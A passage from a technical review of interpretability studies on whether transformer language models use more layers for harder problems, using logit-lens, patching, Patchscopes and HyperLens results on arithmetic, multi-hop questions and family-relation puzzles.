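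These figures cover only correct answers. In a separate analysis of wrong answers, the third token still appeared sooner than the first, but multi-token answers did not need more layers than single-token ones. The number of tokens in an answer therefore doesn't by itself delay the first token.

Chen and colleagues show a similar difference within one answer from GPT-OSS-120B. Words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settle late. The answer "13" settles late when it first appears and tends to settle earlier when the model repeats it, presumably because the model can then copy it from the text.

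They also report that responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens are more often correct. The correlation averages 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, though two of the correlations are negative and each of the 32 is based on only five groups of responses. These correlations don't test the effect of difficulty. If hard questions produced more late-settling tokens and more wrong answers, that would lower the correlation. Repetition might explain why it is positive, since longer responses were more often wrong and may contain more repeated tokens, which settle early.

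The number of hops doesn't reliably push answers later either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied MQuAKE questions with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state from one prompt into another and lets the model continue the text. If the continuation names an entity, they count that entity as decodable from the hidden state. These are the average earliest layers at which they could decode the final answer from the last token of the question:

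| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 8.38 | 5.05 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.11 | 4.64 | 4.24 |

In Llama 3 8B, the answer becomes decodable at earlier layers as the number of hops grows. For four-hop questions, the answer is decodable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity is at the subject of the question (layer 5.61). A model that worked through the hops in order could not produce the answer first. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve likely answers directly from the words of the question.

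The earliest decodable layer is a loose criterion, because each query gets three attempts and a noisy continuation can contain the answer by chance. But in the four-hop case, the answer and the first intermediate entity still became decodable in the same order after the researchers filtered out noisy continuations.

Selection may also affect the results, because the figures include only questions that the model answered correctly. Llama 3 8B got 275 four-hop questions right and another 397 wrong, even though it could recall every fact involved. The ones it got right may be those with a shortcut from the question to the answer. If so, a four-hop question need not take more steps than a two-hop one, and the flat depth scores on MQuAKE are less surprising.

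### Family puzzles with one-word answers

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that avoids several of these problems. Each puzzle is a short story about a family. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to predict "daughter" as the next token, so it can't write out intermediate steps. The stories have 2 to 10 hops and no distracting details, with 100 test stories at each length. All answers are single tokens from a list of 14 relations.

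The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, family relations became readable with high probability at a layer around two-thirds of the way up. This layer varied between model families, coming earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models.

A readable relation isn't necessarily the correct one. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. In some larger ones (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This difference would be expected if longer chains take more layers. Default guesses are a less likely explanation because the possible answers are the same at every length, but they could still contribute if some relations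 are the correct answer more often in short stories. Comparing only stories with the same answer would rule this out.

### Separating readability from information transfer

The lens shows when an answer becomes readable at the last token, but not when the information needed for it arrives. Curth and colleagues used patching to find this out. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed, say from "brother" to "uncle". They then ran the changed story but restored the original residual stream at one token and one layer. Taking the logit difference between the original answer and the new one, they measured

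recovery = (patched difference − changed-story difference) ÷ (original difference − changed-story difference)

and set negative values to zero. If the difference is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6 = 0.5.

The result depends on where they patch:

- Restoring the stream at the changed word works as long as later layers still have to read the relation from that position. Recovery falls once other positions have already taken in the changed relation.
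- Restoring it at the last token works only after the information about the relation has arrived there.
- If neither works at some layer, the information is on its way through other tokens, or spread over several.

Suppose patching the last token gives full recovery from layer 18 onward, but the lens doesn't rank "brother" first until layer 24. The last token then contains all the necessary information from that relation by layer 18, and the next six layers turn it into a readable answer. A lens curve alone would place both processes at layer 24.

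Across the pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers in longer stories. When all the other relations in a story were sibling relations, information also tended to reach the last token earlier in longer stories, which may leave more layers for working out the answer. When the relations were more varied, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it didn't reach the last token earlier. This evidence is more limited than the evidence from the lens, with at most 30 stories per setting, and it includes only stories in which the change altered the model's top prediction.

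The model can therefore use more layers on longer stories by starting earlier, without the answer becoming readable any later. Measuring only the settling layer would not detect this kind of adaptation.

### The effect of fine-tuning

Curth and colleagues then trained the GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family puzzles. In one version, they updated all the weights. In the other, they used LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weight matrices, here only those in the attention parts. Both versions learned to solve new puzzles of the lengths they had trained on, but they used depth differently:

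| | Pretrained | LoRA | All weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer readable later in longer stories | In some larger models | Little evidence | Yes, especially in larger models |
| More layers spent moving information in longer stories | Generally | Yes | Yes, with many more layers in total |
| Accuracy on stories longer than in training | Not applicable | Holds up | Falls |
| Perplexity of GPT-2 Large on general text | 15.6 | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

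(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

In the LoRA models, the lens shows that the correct relation becomes readable at about the same layer for all story lengths. Patching shows that the range of layers that move information between tokens starts earlier and ends later for longer stories.

The LoRA models also show that a model can handle longer problems without settling later. They remained accurate on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the fully retrained models, which settled later on harder stories, became less accurate. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models had already used all their depth on the lengths they trained on. But the longest stories may contain shortcuts, because the puzzle generator allows only three generations and has to fill long chains with siblings.

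The fully retrained models give the clearest evidence that predictions on harder tasks can settle later, but these models could no longer predict ordinary text. They show how a transformer can learn to use its layers when it has only one task. A general model needs its early layers to handle all kinds of text, which may limit how many layers it can use for a puzzle.

Csordás and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. After they updated all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, their summary measure suggested deeper computation, but in single examples only the last one or two tokens before the answer had changed. Small models that they trained on math from scratch did use more layers for later steps, especially when the training loss covered only the answers. The researchers suggest that trying to predict the question, which is unpredictable, takes up layers that the model could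 otherwise use to solve it.

### Right answers lost in late layers

Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first on up to 50% of the 10-hop puzzles at intermediate layers, but on only 10% at the last layer. With 100 puzzles, this gap is too large to be chance, even if one picks the best intermediate layer after seeing the results.

The model's final top token was often a blank ("\_\_\_"), particularly for longer stories. Curth and colleagues caution that the prompt format may be partly responsible. They gave the model plain text so that the answer would be one token, but it had been trained for a chat format. A blank is a reasonable continuation of "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" if the text looks like a worksheet.

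The late layers may therefore have put a blank ahead of the right relation without changing which relation scores highest. Comparing the scores of only the 14 relations can test this. If "grandson" still scores highest among them at the end, only the blank has overtaken it, but if "nephew" now scores higher, the late layers have also changed the order of the relations. Late layers that reduce overconfidence would shrink the right answer's lead but wouldn't normally put a blank ahead of it.

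Late layers can also lose a right answer for reasons unrelated to format. Curth and colleagues cite Halawi and colleagues (2023), who gave models misleading examples in the prompt. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined, perhaps because later layers copied the wrong labels.

In all these cases, agreement with the final output differs from correctness. When a blank becomes the top prediction at the last layer, the stays rule gives a late settling layer, even though the right answer was readable well before. In Phi-4-Reasoning, blanks were especially common for longer stories, so a curve of top-1 overlap could make harder puzzles appear to settle later just because of the prompt format.

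### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results partly to averaging over many tokens and to loose definitions of difficulty. HellaSwag and AIME24 differ in subject, style and length as well as difficulty, and any of these other differences could hide an effect of difficulty or create a false one. The family puzzles, by contrast, vary mainly in the length of the chain.

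The paper's appendix suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation. It reports the relative size of each update and its cosine with the residual stream again, this time on the family puzzles. Updates in some middle and later layers were slightly larger for longer stories when averaged over all tokens, but not at the last token, where one might expect most of the computation for the answer. In most pretrained model families, where the cosines differed at all, they were closer to zero for shorter stories. By the usual interpretation, this would mean that easier stories involve more new computation. So these measures don't agree with the lens even on a controlled task.

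The choice of readout can also determine whether difficulty seems to matter. In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) passed each intermediate state through the last few layers of the model before applying the unembedding. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the state after layer 15 would skip to layer 24 and run through the last five layers. They measured the probability of the top tokens at each layer, averaged over the answer.

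The logit lens gave nearly identical confidence curves for an easy and a hard set of coding tasks. Adding one final layer raised both curves but didn't separate them. With five final layers, confidence rose sooner on the easy set. Lu and colleagues measure the area above each curve by summing 1 minus the confidence over the later layers. The area was 1.78 for the easy set and 3.05 for the hard one. They report larger areas for harder tasks in eight models and in tests of math, logic and general knowledge.

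This area mixes late confidence with low confidence, so it doesn't measure settling. If the easy curve goes through 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the area above it is 1.2. A hard task whose curve has the same shape but 20% less confidence at every layer goes through 0.16, 0.48 and 0.8, and its area is 1.56. The hard task scores higher even though it doesn't settle later. Dividing each curve by its final value would remove this effect. The last layers also receive states they would never receive in a normal run, and with too many such states, the curves for easy and hard tasks become indistinguishable again.

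The studies also used different models. In the family puzzles, the difference between short and long stories appeared mostly in the larger models, but Csordás and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 70B, which is far larger than any model tested on the puzzles, so size alone can't explain the disagreement. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its depth score was flat on MATH and MQuAKE, but on the family puzzles it reached right answers earlier in shorter stories. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tasks or the measures. Computing the depth score on the family puzzles would help show which.
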